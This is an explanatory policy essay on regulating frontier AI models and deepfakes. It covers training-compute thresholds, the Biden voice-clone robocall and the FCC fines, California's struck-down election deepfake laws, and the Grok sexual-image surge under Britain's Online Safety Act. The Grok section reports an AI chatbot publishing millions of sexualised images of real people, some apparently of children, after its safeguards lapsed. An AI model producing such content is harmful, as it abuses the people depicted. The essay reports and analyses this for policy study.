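# Regulating Frontier AI Models and Deepfakes: Do Existing Laws Suffice?

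## What is regulated, and what would count as a new approach

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, video or recording that falsely appears to show a real person, place or event. Governments in Europe, America and Asia have begun to write rules for both. In each debate, some people object that the rules already exist, because fraud is a crime with or without a computer and the buyer of a dangerous product can sue its maker. Others answer that legislators wrote those laws for wrongs that happened more slowly and were easier to see.

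Deepfakes are a form of synthetic media, which includes any image, sound, video or text that AI has generated or altered, whether deceptive or not. Most synthetic media is harmless, but the deceptive kind has become hard to identify by eye. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Luke Emberson and Amreeta Das reported in December 2026 that US adults recognised images from early versions of Midjourney as AI-generated about 71% of the time. For image models released since 2025, the figure was 54%, close to chance.

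Frontier models are harder to define. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines them as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to put public safety at severe risk. A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The word "could" matters because many of the safeguards the paper proposes apply before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous. The definition leaves out narrow systems, such as a program that searches for toxic molecules, partly because it is easier to hold someone liable for building something dangerous on purpose.

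Frontier models and deepfakes are discussed together because lawmakers face the same choice with both, which is whether to target use, content or capability. When a caller uses a cloned voice to trick a pensioner out of her savings, the law can punish the fraud, whatever the tool. It can impose a duty on the recording, such as a label, whatever the purpose. Or it can regulate the voice-cloning software and the company that supplies it. When a frontier model helps an intruder break into a hospital's network, the law can likewise punish the break-in, restrict the attack code, or require the developer to test for the ability before release. Older laws mostly target use, which in these examples means the fraud and the break-in.

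### Measuring a frontier model

Capability is hard to write into a statute, and Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their own definition was too imprecise for one. Legislators have therefore used training compute as a proxy, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives four reasons for this choice: models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, developers can estimate the figure before training starts, outsiders can in principle check it without seeing trade secrets, and, because compute is expensive, a high threshold covers only companies with a great deal of money.

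The usual estimate needs two numbers, the model's parameters (the adjustable values that training sets) and the tokens, or pieces of words, in its training data. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter. Working backwards to correct the parameters takes about twice as many again, so each token costs roughly six operations per parameter:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

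EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, while California's disclosure law sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, that comes to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold but 38% of California's. With the same data, a model would need about 1.07 trillion parameters to reach California's threshold. A more detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues, which accounts for the longer texts used in training, gives 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama.

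Six per cent makes no real difference for Llama, but it would matter for V4-Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*, but it activates only 49 billion per token, and the formula uses only active parameters. Trilogy AI's *The Gap Closes Again* puts the training data at 33 trillion tokens. The formula gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 3% below the European threshold. Training after the main run also counts towards the total, and 3 × 10²³ FLOP of it would be enough to reach the threshold. From these figures, nobody outside DeepSeek can say with confidence whether V4-Pro is above or below it.

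Developers can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the share of that speed achieved. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, does this stage by stage and arrives at 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP for the largest model, about 2.2 times what a flat assumption of 30% utilisation would have given. The choice does not affect whether that model crosses the European threshold, because even chips running at full speed throughout would have reached only a fourteenth of it. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation because it is simple and reveals less about how a company trains its models, though they stress that both methods give approximations.

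A more serious problem is that training compute is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do. Better algorithms get more from each operation, and a model can make up for less training by using more compute when it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that may take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass, but only 10²⁴ in one that samples many answers or reasons at length. Either threshold would miss the second model. Erben and colleagues would therefore use compute to select the ten or twenty most advanced models for scrutiny, and would revise the number regularly. On that view, the threshold determines who must answer a regulator's questions, and judging whether a model is safe requires other evidence.

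### The instruments, from lightest to heaviest

Governments have nine main instruments, listed below by severity. The order is rough, since a large damages award can hurt a company more than a ban on a minor product.

1. Guidance on old law: a regulator explains how statutes already in force apply to AI, and adds no duty.
2. Disclosure: a developer publishes or files facts about its models, for instance its safety framework, the written account of how it assesses and limits severe risks.
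3. Labelling: whoever makes or publishes synthetic media marks it as such, visibly or inside the file.
4. Removal duties: a platform takes down a defined kind of content, usually after a complaint and within a deadline.
5. Incident reports: a developer tells an authority when something has gone seriously wrong.
6. Audits: outsiders check a developer's statements against its records, its practices or the model itself.
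7. Liability: a court orders a developer, or a deployer (whoever uses the system in their own activity), to pay for harm.
8. Bans: the law forbids a tool or a use outright.
9. Pre-release approval: a developer may not release a model until a public authority permits it.

Guidance needs no new statute, and liability often doesn't either, but people disagree about what else counts as new. Jovan Kurbalija, who directs the DiploFoundation, argues in CircleID's *Rethinking AI Regulation* that existing law is enough because law governs people, not tools. Yet he also wants to rewrite Section 230, the 1996 US provision that shields online platforms from liability for much of what users post, and which in his view now shields companies from liability for AI-made harm. That would be a bigger change than many AI bills contain, so the date of a statute is a poor test of whether an approach is new. A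 rule is a new approach if it applies specifically to AI content or AI models, or if it imposes duties before any harm has occurred on people whom older law would have left alone until afterwards.

### The case that existing law suffices

*Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (Easterbrook, 1996) is the classic argument against a separate law for computer networks. Many court cases involve people who sell horses, race them or get kicked by them, but a course on "the law of the horse" would teach little, because the principles that decide those cases belong to contract, property and tort. Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, also urged restraint because he thought lawyers' predictions about technology were usually wrong, saying that "the blind are not good trailblazers." At the time, the law had not yet settled how to deal with photocopiers.

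Easterbrook's remark about copying bears most directly on deepfakes. Networks made copying easier, which might tempt more people to break the law. He thought this was a reason to have more prosecutors, but not to change the substance of the law. Forgery and defamation are also old wrongs, and AI has made them easier to commit.

Easterbrook did want some new rules. He favoured property rights in internet domain names and clearer rights for authors, so that people could bargain over them and correct a legislature's mistakes by private agreement. Bargaining works for a songwriter and a radio station, but it helps much less when a stranger has put a woman's face into a pornographic video, because she has nothing she wants to sell and may never learn who to bargain with.

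For synthetic media, the most thorough early test of the position came from New Zealand. For *Perception inception* (2019), Barraclough and Barnes spent nine months at the research company Brainbox matching possible harms to the country's laws. According to a press release on Scoop, a New Zealand news site, "at least 16" acts and formal guidelines are relevant. They include privacy, defamation and electoral law, the Crimes Act, the Fair Trading Act and the Harmful Digital Communications Act 2015. The 2015 act covers any information someone posts about a victim, true or false, if it causes serious emotional distress, and a court can order the poster to take the material down, publish a correction or apologise.

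However, not all sixteen instruments are remedies. The list includes the Evidence Act, the platforms' own guidelines and the Bill of Rights Act, which protects the maker of a deepfake and limits what the state may do about it. Barraclough and Barnes acknowledged several obstacles: few forensic experts, high costs, slow procedures, and makers whom nobody can identify. They were still "not convinced" that substantial new law was necessary, partly because the same obstacles would hamper a new statute. They expected any necessary change to take the form of careful amendment.

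Some New Zealanders have since concluded that an amendment is due. The Listener reported that Laura McClure, a member of parliament, had shown the chamber a blurred fake nude of herself that she had made with easily accessible online tools. She was concerned that current law does not explicitly cover such images. In *Fake Images, Real Harm*, Graham makes the academic case for criminalising non-consensual intimate deepfakes. McClure and Graham both treat the gap in the law's wording as more urgent than Barraclough and Barnes did in the Brainbox study, though neither refutes that study, which had left room for amendment.

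In the United States, the argument relies on free speech. The Reason Foundation's *Deepfakes, AI, and existing laws*, a policy brief by Richard Sill, argues that libel and slander law already protect people from false depictions, and that rules on political deepfakes could deter satirists who don't intend to deceive anyone. The brief is less critical of laws on sexual deepfakes, which it reports 39 states have passed and describes as extensions of existing prohibitions. A defender of existing law can thus easily accept a good deal of new legislation by treating it as an extension of the old.

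Rothman (2026) adds in *Grammarly Lawsuit Shows Existing Laws Can Combat Deepfakes* that a new law can leave victims worse off. The journalist Julia Angwin had sued the writing tool Grammarly for allegedly offering users edits in the style of named writers without the writers' consent, and had called for a federal statute, the NO FAKES Act. Rothman, a law professor, replied that Angwin already had a strong claim under the right of publicity, the right to control commercial and other uses of one's name, likeness or voice, and probably further claims for false endorsement. But the bill as drafted would let other people authorise a digital replica of someone without adequate proof that the person had agreed.

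Yet the right of publicity was once new law itself. *Dignity and Deepfakes* (Goodyear, 2026) recounts that it emerged in the late nineteenth century because the portable camera and the mass press had together created an injury that had no legal remedy. This history partly supports both sides, since general principles can apply to many new situations, but someone first had to add this one to the law.

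### The case for new rules

Lessig (1999) replied to Easterbrook in *The Law of the Horse* that law is only one of four constraints on behaviour. The others are social norms, prices and what he called architecture, meaning the physical world or, online, the code. A statute against selling pornography to children works in a shop, where the seller can see that a buyer is a child, but fails online, where the seller cannot see the buyer. Old rules depend on unstated facts about the world, and a technology can make those facts no longer true.

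Before deepfakes, convincing footage of an event was hard to produce unless the event had happened. Lessig also disputed the idea that a fall in cost calls only for more enforcement. His example was junk email, which flourished because ten million addresses cost $100 and the mail system did little to check who was sending. A law that made senders label such messages would raise their costs and make sending them less worthwhile. Law can also act on the software itself, for instance by encouraging browsers that signal that a user is a child. Compulsory marks on synthetic media are a similar approach. Lessig warned that when a government regulates through software, people may mistake its choice for a fact of nature and never hold anyone to account.

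Anderljung and colleagues go further, because the harms they have in mind may be too large for courts to remedy afterwards. They describe three problems. First, dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, because particular skills sometimes improve suddenly as models grow, and users find new ones after release by adding tools or writing better instructions. Second, safe deployment is difficult, because people find ways around a model's refusals and the same output may be harmless or harmful depending on who wants it. Third, models spread, as happened when Meta shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers in 2023 and copies were circulating on public websites within about a week. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT.

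Sector-specific rules do not address these problems well. A hospital regulator can supervise hospitals, but it has no authority over a criminal with a copied model, and the developer, the only party that could have tested the model beforehand, is outside the sector. Anderljung and colleagues therefore proposed safety standards, registration and reporting requirements so that regulators could see what developers were building, and enforcement by a supervisory authority or possibly through licensing. Several of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which could afford a licence more easily than a start-up could, though they also warned of overregulation.

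The first problem the paper identifies also weakens the case for licensing, its strictest remedy. If nobody can test a general-purpose model for everything it might do, a licensing authority cannot either, and its approval could give people more confidence in a model than the tests justify. The paper proposes monitoring models after release and reassessing them when new abilities come to light. That helps while the developer still controls access, but the developer cannot withdraw a model's files once they are on the open internet.

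Easterbrook, whose remedy is more prosecution, assumes that someone can find the offender and that a penalty or payment can address the harm. Anderljung and colleagues assume that tests are good enough to justify stopping a company that hasn't hurt anyone. Which assumption is safer depends on the harm, so the dispute is easier to judge case by case.

### Four ways a law can fall short

A law can fail to prevent or remedy a harm for four quite different reasons.

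A coverage gap exists where no rule applies to the conduct or to the party able to prevent it. For example, the Harmful Digital Communications Act does not apply to someone who makes a degrading deepfake but does not send it to anyone or mention it.

An information gap exists where a rule applies but the regulator or the victim cannot get the information they need to use it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that no existing regime has an independent technical way to check the training compute that developers report.

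There is a timing gap when a rule takes effect only after harm that nobody can undo or compensate. For example, a New Zealand court may order a video's removal after it has already "travelled halfway around the world", as Barraclough and Barnes put it.

An enforcement gap exists when a rule applies and could work, but the authorities enforce it slowly or not at all. Barraclough and Barnes warned that because so many statutes apply, agencies may send a complainant from one to another before any of them examines the complaint.

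Each kind of gap has a different remedy. Only a coverage gap calls for a new prohibition or a wider definition. Reporting duties and audits can close an information gap, and a timing gap calls for duties that apply earlier. An enforcement gap may need only staff and money, in which case another statute would go unenforced too. The same four questions therefore apply to each of the ten cases that follow: did a rule cover the conduct, could the regulator see what was happening, did the rule apply early enough, and did anyone enforce it?

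## The faked Biden phone call and the election deepfake laws that followed

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a phone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. The caller told them to "save your vote for the November election" and said that voting on Tuesday would only help Republicans elect Donald Trump again. Biden had not recorded the message, and people who vote in a primary can still vote in the general election. His name was not on the ballot because his party had not approved the state's early date, so local supporters were asking voters to write it in.

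The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone and broadcast regulator, described in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024) how the political consultant Steve Kramer arranged the call. Kramer wrote the script and included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's, to get people's attention. At 8:57 on the Saturday morning he emailed it to an acquaintance, a New Orleans street magician who knew the technology. The magician used ElevenLabs voice software and sent back two versions at 10:13. Kramer's father paid the magician $150 for them. Kramer hired the firm Voice Broadcasting to play the recording to a list of likely Democratic voters. He chose as the caller ID the phone number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was helping to lead the write-in campaign.

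The firm had placed 9,581 calls by 7:12 on Sunday evening. Nobody has established how many people heard the message, since some calls went to answering machines and Kramer spoke of only 5,000 recipients.

The calls could be traced, although Kramer had told the magician that the false number made this impossible. Phone companies keep records of who handed each call to whom, and an industry group used them to trace many of the calls to Lingo Telecom, which had first put them on the network. Lingo pointed to a company called Life Corp., whose answer to an FCC subpoena on 7 February, seventeen days after the calls, led to Voice Broadcasting and its client. The public learned Kramer's name later that month, when the magician went to the press. Few deepfakes are so easy to investigate, because someone who posts a video anonymously may leave no comparable trail.

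### What the telephone laws covered

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act dates from 1991, when the concern was recorded sales calls. According to the law firm Orrick's *FCC ruling determines AI calls are subject to TCPA regulations* (2024), the Act forbids calls to home lines that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's prior express consent, with some exceptions, and sets similar limits for mobile phones and emergency lines. On 8 February 2024 the FCC (2024) announced a unanimous ruling that AI-generated voices count as "artificial". The ruling was guidance on an existing law, which made it the lightest of the legal measures.

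Robocalls that use AI voices remain legal under the FCC's ruling, subject to the same restrictions as other artificial or prerecorded calls, according to an alert from the law firm Wiley, *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024). A pharmacy can still use a synthetic voice to phone a customer who has agreed to it, although the FCC announced in its headline that it had made AI voices in robocalls illegal. The ruling also mattered less to the New Hampshire case than its timing suggests, because Kramer's message was a recording and the 1991 act already covered recordings, whether the voice was human or synthetic. The ruling matters more for software that holds a live conversation, where there is no recording.

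The FCC accused neither Kramer nor Lingo of breaking the 1991 act (Inside Global Tech, 2024). It fined Kramer under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which forbids knowingly transmitting misleading caller ID information with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. Kramer had specified in writing that the calls show the number of the former party chair, who had nothing to do with them. To prove his intent, the FCC pointed to the message and the cloned voice, which he had hoped would keep people from voting, and to the confused callers he had directed to the chair.

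Kramer's offence was calling from a number that wasn't his, and the cloned voice was evidence of his intent. He would have owed the same fine if he had hired a good impressionist, and nothing under this act if he had used his own number. The law firm Cooley (2024) made a similar point when the FCC first proposed the penalties. The case therefore shows that old law can catch a person who uses a deepfake carelessly, but not that it covers deepfakes in general.

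The FCC's arithmetic was simple. It starts from $1,000 a call in mass-spoofing cases. It doubled that amount because Kramer had acted deliberately, egregiously and with substantial harm, and applied the result to the 3,000 calls that its staff had checked:

$1,000 × 2 × 3,000 = $6 million

At the same rate, all 9,581 calls would have cost him about $19.2 million.

American carriers attach a digital signature to calls, showing how sure they are that the caller may use the number shown. According to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra, Lingo wrongly gave these calls the highest level of assurance, even though the number shown to voters was false. The FCC proposed a $2 million penalty. In August 2024 Lingo settled for $1 million and agreed to check its customers more strictly.

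Kramer confirmed receiving the notice of his proposed fine but otherwise ignored it. The FCC's final order in September 2024 gave him thirty days to pay, after which the agency could ask the Department of Justice to collect. It is unclear whether the government has collected any of the money.

New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer on felony charges of voter suppression and misdemeanour charges of impersonating a candidate. He argued that the primary was effectively a straw poll because the national party had not sanctioned it, and that Biden was not a candidate in it. A jury acquitted him on every count in June 2025. Juries give no reasons, so it is unclear whether the jurors thought the statutes did not cover his conduct or doubted the state's case. The League of Women Voters and several voters also sued Kramer and the phone companies in federal court under the Voting Rights Act and the 1991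 telephone act. The court ordered Kramer to pay three voters a total of $22,500.

So a rule covered part of the conduct, and the regulator could see what had happened. Enforcement is harder to judge. The FCC took eight months to issue a final order against a man who had publicly confessed after five weeks, and the company that carried the calls is the only party known to have paid a large sum.

### What the new state laws prohibited

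Some legislators wanted to regulate the deepfake itself. Minnesota had passed such a law in 2023, before the New Hampshire call, and tightened it in 2024. The law is separate from the state's ban on AI tools that undress people. It makes it a crime to spread a deepfake shortly before an election with intent to hurt a candidate or influence the result, if the person spreading it knows it is a deepfake or recklessly ignores the possibility. It applies only if the person depicted did not consent and the fake is realistic enough for a reasonable viewer to believe, and it has no exception for labeled deepfakes.

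California's election deepfake laws grew out of a dispute over a parody. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political humour as "Mr Reagan", published a mock campaign advertisement in which a clone of Vice President Kamala Harris's voice called her a diversity hire. Governor Gavin Newsom responded that such manipulation should be illegal, and in September he signed two bills addressing it. Kohls sued the same day. The satirical website The Babylon Bee and the social media companies X and Rumble later sued as well.

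Assembly Bill (AB) 2839 applied to people who distribute election material. It covered "materially deceptive" media, meaning digitally made or altered images or sound that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record. Within 120 days of an election, the law banned distributing such media if it showed a candidate doing or saying something they had not and was reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or chances. It also banned fakes of election officials, ballots and voting machines that were likely to undermine confidence in the result. Anyone who received the material could sue for damages. Parody and candidates' fakes of themselves were lawful only with a disclaimer.

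AB 2655 applied to large platforms. It would have required them to remove election deepfakes that users reported close to a vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). The deadline was 72 hours, according to the Pew Research Center (2025). Platforms would also have had to label some other content as fake. Together, the two laws would have covered both the people who spread fakes and the companies that host them. Federal judge John Mendez struck down both in August 2025, for different reasons.

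### The First Amendment and the person who posts

The First Amendment protects much false speech, because otherwise the government would decide what is true. American courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that single out speech for its subject or message. The state must prove that the law serves a compelling interest in the least restrictive way, and most laws fail this test. A few old categories of speech, such as fraud and defamation, get much less protection, but the Supreme Court keeps these categories narrow.

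In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge Mendez found that AB 2839 discriminated by content because it applied only to certain subjects, such as candidates and ballots. He found that it also discriminated by viewpoint, because it banned a fake of a mayor taking a bribe but not one of the same mayor rescuing a child, although either could mislead voters. And it treated speakers differently, since it let candidates and broadcasters publish, with a disclaimer, fakes that other speakers could not publish at all.

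California replied that the law exempted parody and applied only to material falsely presented as a record of real events. It also compared the law to defamation and fraud laws. Mendez rejected the defamation comparison because AB 2839 required only that harm be "reasonably likely", and because it protected a candidate's electoral prospects as well as reputation. Fraud requires that someone relied on the lie and was harmed as a result, and AB 2839 required neither.

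The caller ID law has no such requirement either. The FCC did not have to show that any New Hampshire voter had believed the call, only that Kramer had meant to defraud. But the caller ID law applies to a false number whatever the caller says, which makes it much easier to defend under the First Amendment. Kramer never contested the fine, so no court has examined that defence in his case.

Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. He struck the law down because it was not the least restrictive way to do so, and because it was too vague for people to know what it prohibited. He had written in his preliminary ruling of October 2024 that most of the law "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel" (Fortune, 2024). One reason was the disclaimer, which had to be as large as the largest other text on the screen and would have filled the whole frame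 in Kohls's video.

The first ruling left in place only AB 2839's requirement that audio-only recordings include a spoken disclaimer, which was the part of the law most relevant to the Biden call. By August 2025, Mendez had concluded that the remaining provisions covered too little of the problem to justify keeping them, and he struck down the entire law.

### Section 230 and the platform

Mendez did not rule on the First Amendment claims against AB 2655, because Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act was enough to decide the case. Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, soon after a New York court had treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of its users' messages, partly because Prodigy moderated them. That ruling gave companies a reason not to moderate. Section 230 removed that reason by providing that the law may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker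 of information someone else provided. It also protects services that remove material or supply filtering tools, and it overrides conflicting state laws.

The protection covers the service, and the person who made the post remains liable for it. On the usual reading, deciding whether to take down a user's post is a publisher's decision, so a state may not penalise a platform for deciding wrongly. AB 2655 would have imposed such penalties. Mendez said from the bench that "no parts of the statute are severable because the entire statute is preempted" (Daily Journal, *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law*, 2025).

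His *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) is narrower than that remark. It stops California from enforcing the law against X and Rumble only. But it declares that applying the law to any provider of an interactive computer service would violate Section 230, so another platform could expect to win the same argument before him. Other judges can disagree with both of his rulings, since a federal trial court's decisions do not bind other courts.

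Under the two rulings, a state that regulates the person who posts a fake must satisfy the First Amendment, and a state that regulates the platform must also get past Section 230, which only Congress can change. Better drafting might solve the First Amendment problem. A law limited to knowing lies about when, where or how to vote would be much closer to a fraud law than AB 2839 was, and it would have covered much of Kramer's message.

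### Minnesota and Montana

Minnesota's law has lasted longer. Kohls challenged it together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared one of his videos, but in January 2025 a federal judge refused to suspend it. She found that Kohls was in no danger of prosecution because no reasonable person would mistake his labelled parodies for real videos, and that Franson had waited too long to sue. An appeals court upheld the refusal. Neither court decided whether the law is constitutional, and on Mendez's reasoning a criminal ban that makes no exception for labelled content would be harder to defend than AB 2839. X filed its own suit in April 2025, relying on the First Amendment and Section 230.

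The judge also excluded a declaration from the state's expert on the dangers of deepfakes because it cited academic articles that did not exist. The expert had used ChatGPT to help draft it.

Montana tried a milder approach, requiring political advertisements to disclose their use of AI. Charles (2026) reported in *Judge Blocks Montana From Enforcing This Law Against AI Deepfakes* that a federal judge had blocked the law on First Amendment grounds that September. The judge, Susan Watters, ruled for a political action committee accused of breaking it, according to Hansen in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*. Evidently, a disclosure duty can be challenged even though it is lighter than a ban. The general labelling duties that some governments impose on all synthetic media raise different questions.

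### Whether a correction can come in time

These cases reflect a disagreement about what should happen when someone lies to voters. American courts prefer counter-speech, in which other people answer the lie with the truth. The Supreme Court relied on this idea in 2012 when it struck down a law against falsely claiming military medals, and Mendez treated counter-speech as a less restrictive alternative to AB 2839. He conceded that deepfakes pose serious risks, but wrote that the challenges "cannot be quashed through censorship or legislative fiat" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025).

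The states' best argument in response is the timing gap, which is especially clear in elections because the voting date is fixed. California's legislature warned that a fake could reach millions of people within seconds. A correction published the day after the vote is useless to anyone who stayed home because of the fake, and no court will rerun an election because a video was false.

New Hampshire offers some evidence on this point, and it supports the courts' view more than one might expect. Kramer had asked for the calls to start at 6:15 on Sunday evening. At about 6:17 the former party chair heard from a man who had just received one, and ten more calls followed by eight o'clock. The former chair spent that evening and all of Monday correcting the message for as many people as possible. By Monday the national press was covering the fake, and the White House had confirmed that Biden did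 not record it. Voting began on Tuesday, and Biden won as a write-in candidate. Nobody measured how many of the people who heard the call also heard the correction.

However, this fake was unusually easy to debunk. Kramer later said he had picked that phone number because he knew its owner "would blow it up", and he claimed that he had wanted to expose the danger of AI. A forger who wanted the lie to last would not have sent the replies to the person best placed to refute it. A candidate for a county council would also have no White House press office to respond to a fake.

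California's laws probably would also have been no faster. Suppose Kramer had posted the recording on a social media platform at 6:15 that Sunday evening and someone had reported it at once. Under AB 2655, the platform could have waited until 6:15 on Wednesday evening to remove it, nearly a day after the polls closed. A lawsuit under AB 2839 would have needed a judge willing to act within hours. The new laws mostly offer deterrence, but New Hampshire's existing felony law did not deter Kramer, who thought he could not be caught.

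### The federal impersonation rule

Congress has not replaced the election deepfake rules that courts have removed. The FCC proposed in 2024 that callers and broadcast political advertisements disclose their use of AI, but in September 2026 the lawyer Matthew Shapanka wrote in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that there were still no federal rules on AI in elections and no consensus among state laws.

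The closest thing to a general federal rule on impersonation is the *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses*, issued by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. The rule took effect on 1 April 2024 and forbids impersonating a government body, a business, or their officials or agents in interstate commerce, with or without AI. It fits scams such as a caller posing as a tax inspector to demand money. It fits Kramer's call less well because he imitated an official but was not selling anything. It also fits poorly when the person imitated is a challenger who holds no office, and so represents neither a government nor a business.

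In 2024 the FTC proposed to address part of this coverage gap. Its *Proposed Amendments to Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* would have prohibited the impersonation of individuals and extended liability to further parties. The FTC held a hearing in January 2025, according to *FTC Impersonation Scams Rule Comments*, a timeline from the advocacy group Truth in Advertising. The amendments would also have changed the rule's title, but the FTC was still using the old title in September 2026, so it had apparently not adopted them.

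That month the FTC (2026) asked for comments on a different change, aimed at platforms. Search engines and social media companies use software to show each advertisement to the people most likely to respond, and it works as well for scammers as for legitimate businesses. The agency complained that these companies profit from this targeting "regardless of whether the third parties are legitimate", in a notice quoted in MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026). *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Updating Impersonation Rule* (2026) adds that the FTC's announcement proposed no specific rule text and left open the possibility of other action.

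The proposal would target a company that earns money from the impersonation and could check its customers, rather than the impersonator, who is hard to find. The FCC took a similar approach with Lingo. Platforms would probably invoke Section 230, but the FTC could argue that the proposal concerns their own advertising tools and does not punish them merely for hosting other people's words. The proposal would do little about unpaid posts or phone calls.

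Comments closed on 30 November 2026, according to the regulatory tracker PRIA. The FTC published its first notice on impersonation in December 2021, and the rule took effect two years and three months later. At the same pace, a rule for platforms would take effect around the start of 2029, after the next presidential election.

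## Sexual images made with Grok under British and European platform law

The election fakes came from users, and platforms and phone companies only passed them on. But in December 2025, Grok, the social network X's own chatbot, began to make and publish sexual images of real people on a huge scale. Elon Musk's company xAI owned X and developed Grok.

Grok has a public account on X. Anyone can reply to another person's photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and the result appears publicly under the original post. More and more users asked it to undress people, mostly women. A plain request to put someone in a bikini was enough, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief from the European research group AI Forensics. In late December Musk announced a feature for editing any picture on X with one click, and on the 31st he posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini, after which requests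 soared. Within days Grok's account had posted an admission of "lapses in safeguards", which Fatimah quoted in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (2026) for the German broadcaster DW.

Around 9 January, X limited image generation to paying customers. On 14 January, it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid.

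### How many images Grok made

Three studies measured what Grok posted on X. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for AI Forensics, used 20,000 images gathered on 2 January without filtering by content. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), an analysis for The New York Times, covered 525,000 images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2026) used a random sample of 20,000 images for *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children*. All three used AI models to sort the images and had people check some of the results.

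| Study | Period covered | Found in the images examined | Extrapolated to all of Grok's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal attire; 30 images showed girls or very young women in minimal attire | No estimate |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women | 1.8 million of 4.4 million, for 31 December to 8 January |
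| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 12,995 sexualised images, of which 101 probably showed children | 3,002,712 and 23,338, out of 4.6 million |

The Center scaled up its totals from a sample in which each image represents about 231 on X. Sampling error matters little for the estimate of three million, but the estimate for children rests on only 101 images. Chance alone could put the true figure for children anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000, not counting any sorting mistakes. The Center also counted more than three times as many images of children as Bouchaud did in a sample of the same size. The later period and different definitions may explain the difference.

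"Sexualised" is also a much wider category than "illegal". The Center counted realistic pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. It did not look at the users' requests or the original photographs, so it could not tell how many of the people had consented or how many originals were already sexual. AI Forensics pointed out that many laws cover only sexually explicit images, so a woman whom Grok has put in a bikini may have no claim under them.

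The three studies together also show that the problem began before Musk posted his bikini picture. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that post and about fourteen times as many in the next nine. Most of the period Bouchaud studied falls before that jump, yet more than half of the images already showed people in minimal attire. Musk's post and the new feature greatly increased a use of Grok that anyone who checked its output in late December could have noticed. Only 6% of Bouchaud's images showed a public figure.

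The restrictions had an effect on X, where AI Forensics found that the share of images showing minimal attire had fallen below 10% by 13 and 14 January. The restrictions did not extend to Grok's own website and app, where users could still make far more explicit images, including full nudity. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reported that 29 of the 101 images of children in the Center's sample were still public on 15 January. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* added that even after X removed a post, the image still opened from its direct link.

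### What the Online Safety Act required of X

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 places duties on online services, which the communications regulator Ofcom enforces. The Act lists intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material among its priority illegal content. A platform must assess the risk that users will encounter such content, take proportionate measures to prevent this, minimise how long the content stays online, and remove it swiftly once aware of it. These duties took effect in March 2025, nine months before the surge in sexual images made with Grok. The Act also requires a platform to carry out a new risk assessment before making a significant change to its service, and adding a feature for editing strangers' photographs would seem to be such a change.

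To establish that X broke the Act, Ofcom has to show that the company's risk assessment was not "suitable and sufficient" or that its precautions were inadequate. The presence of an illegal image on the platform is not enough. Ofcom therefore needs to know what X's staff considered and decided before the launch, which takes longer to establish than whether a picture is illegal.

Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). In the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance, it can ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to withdraw from a site, or internet providers to block it. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *Grok ban remains on table, but UK regulator warns of 'high bar'* that in late January officials still considered a block possible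 but did not expect it to be easy to obtain.

### The same image on X and in the Grok app

On 3 February 2026, Ofcom (2026) set out the limits of its powers over chatbots under the Online Safety Act. The Act covers services where users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. It does not cover a chatbot that provides none of these services, and even when a chatbot is covered, the Act does not apply to everything it generates.

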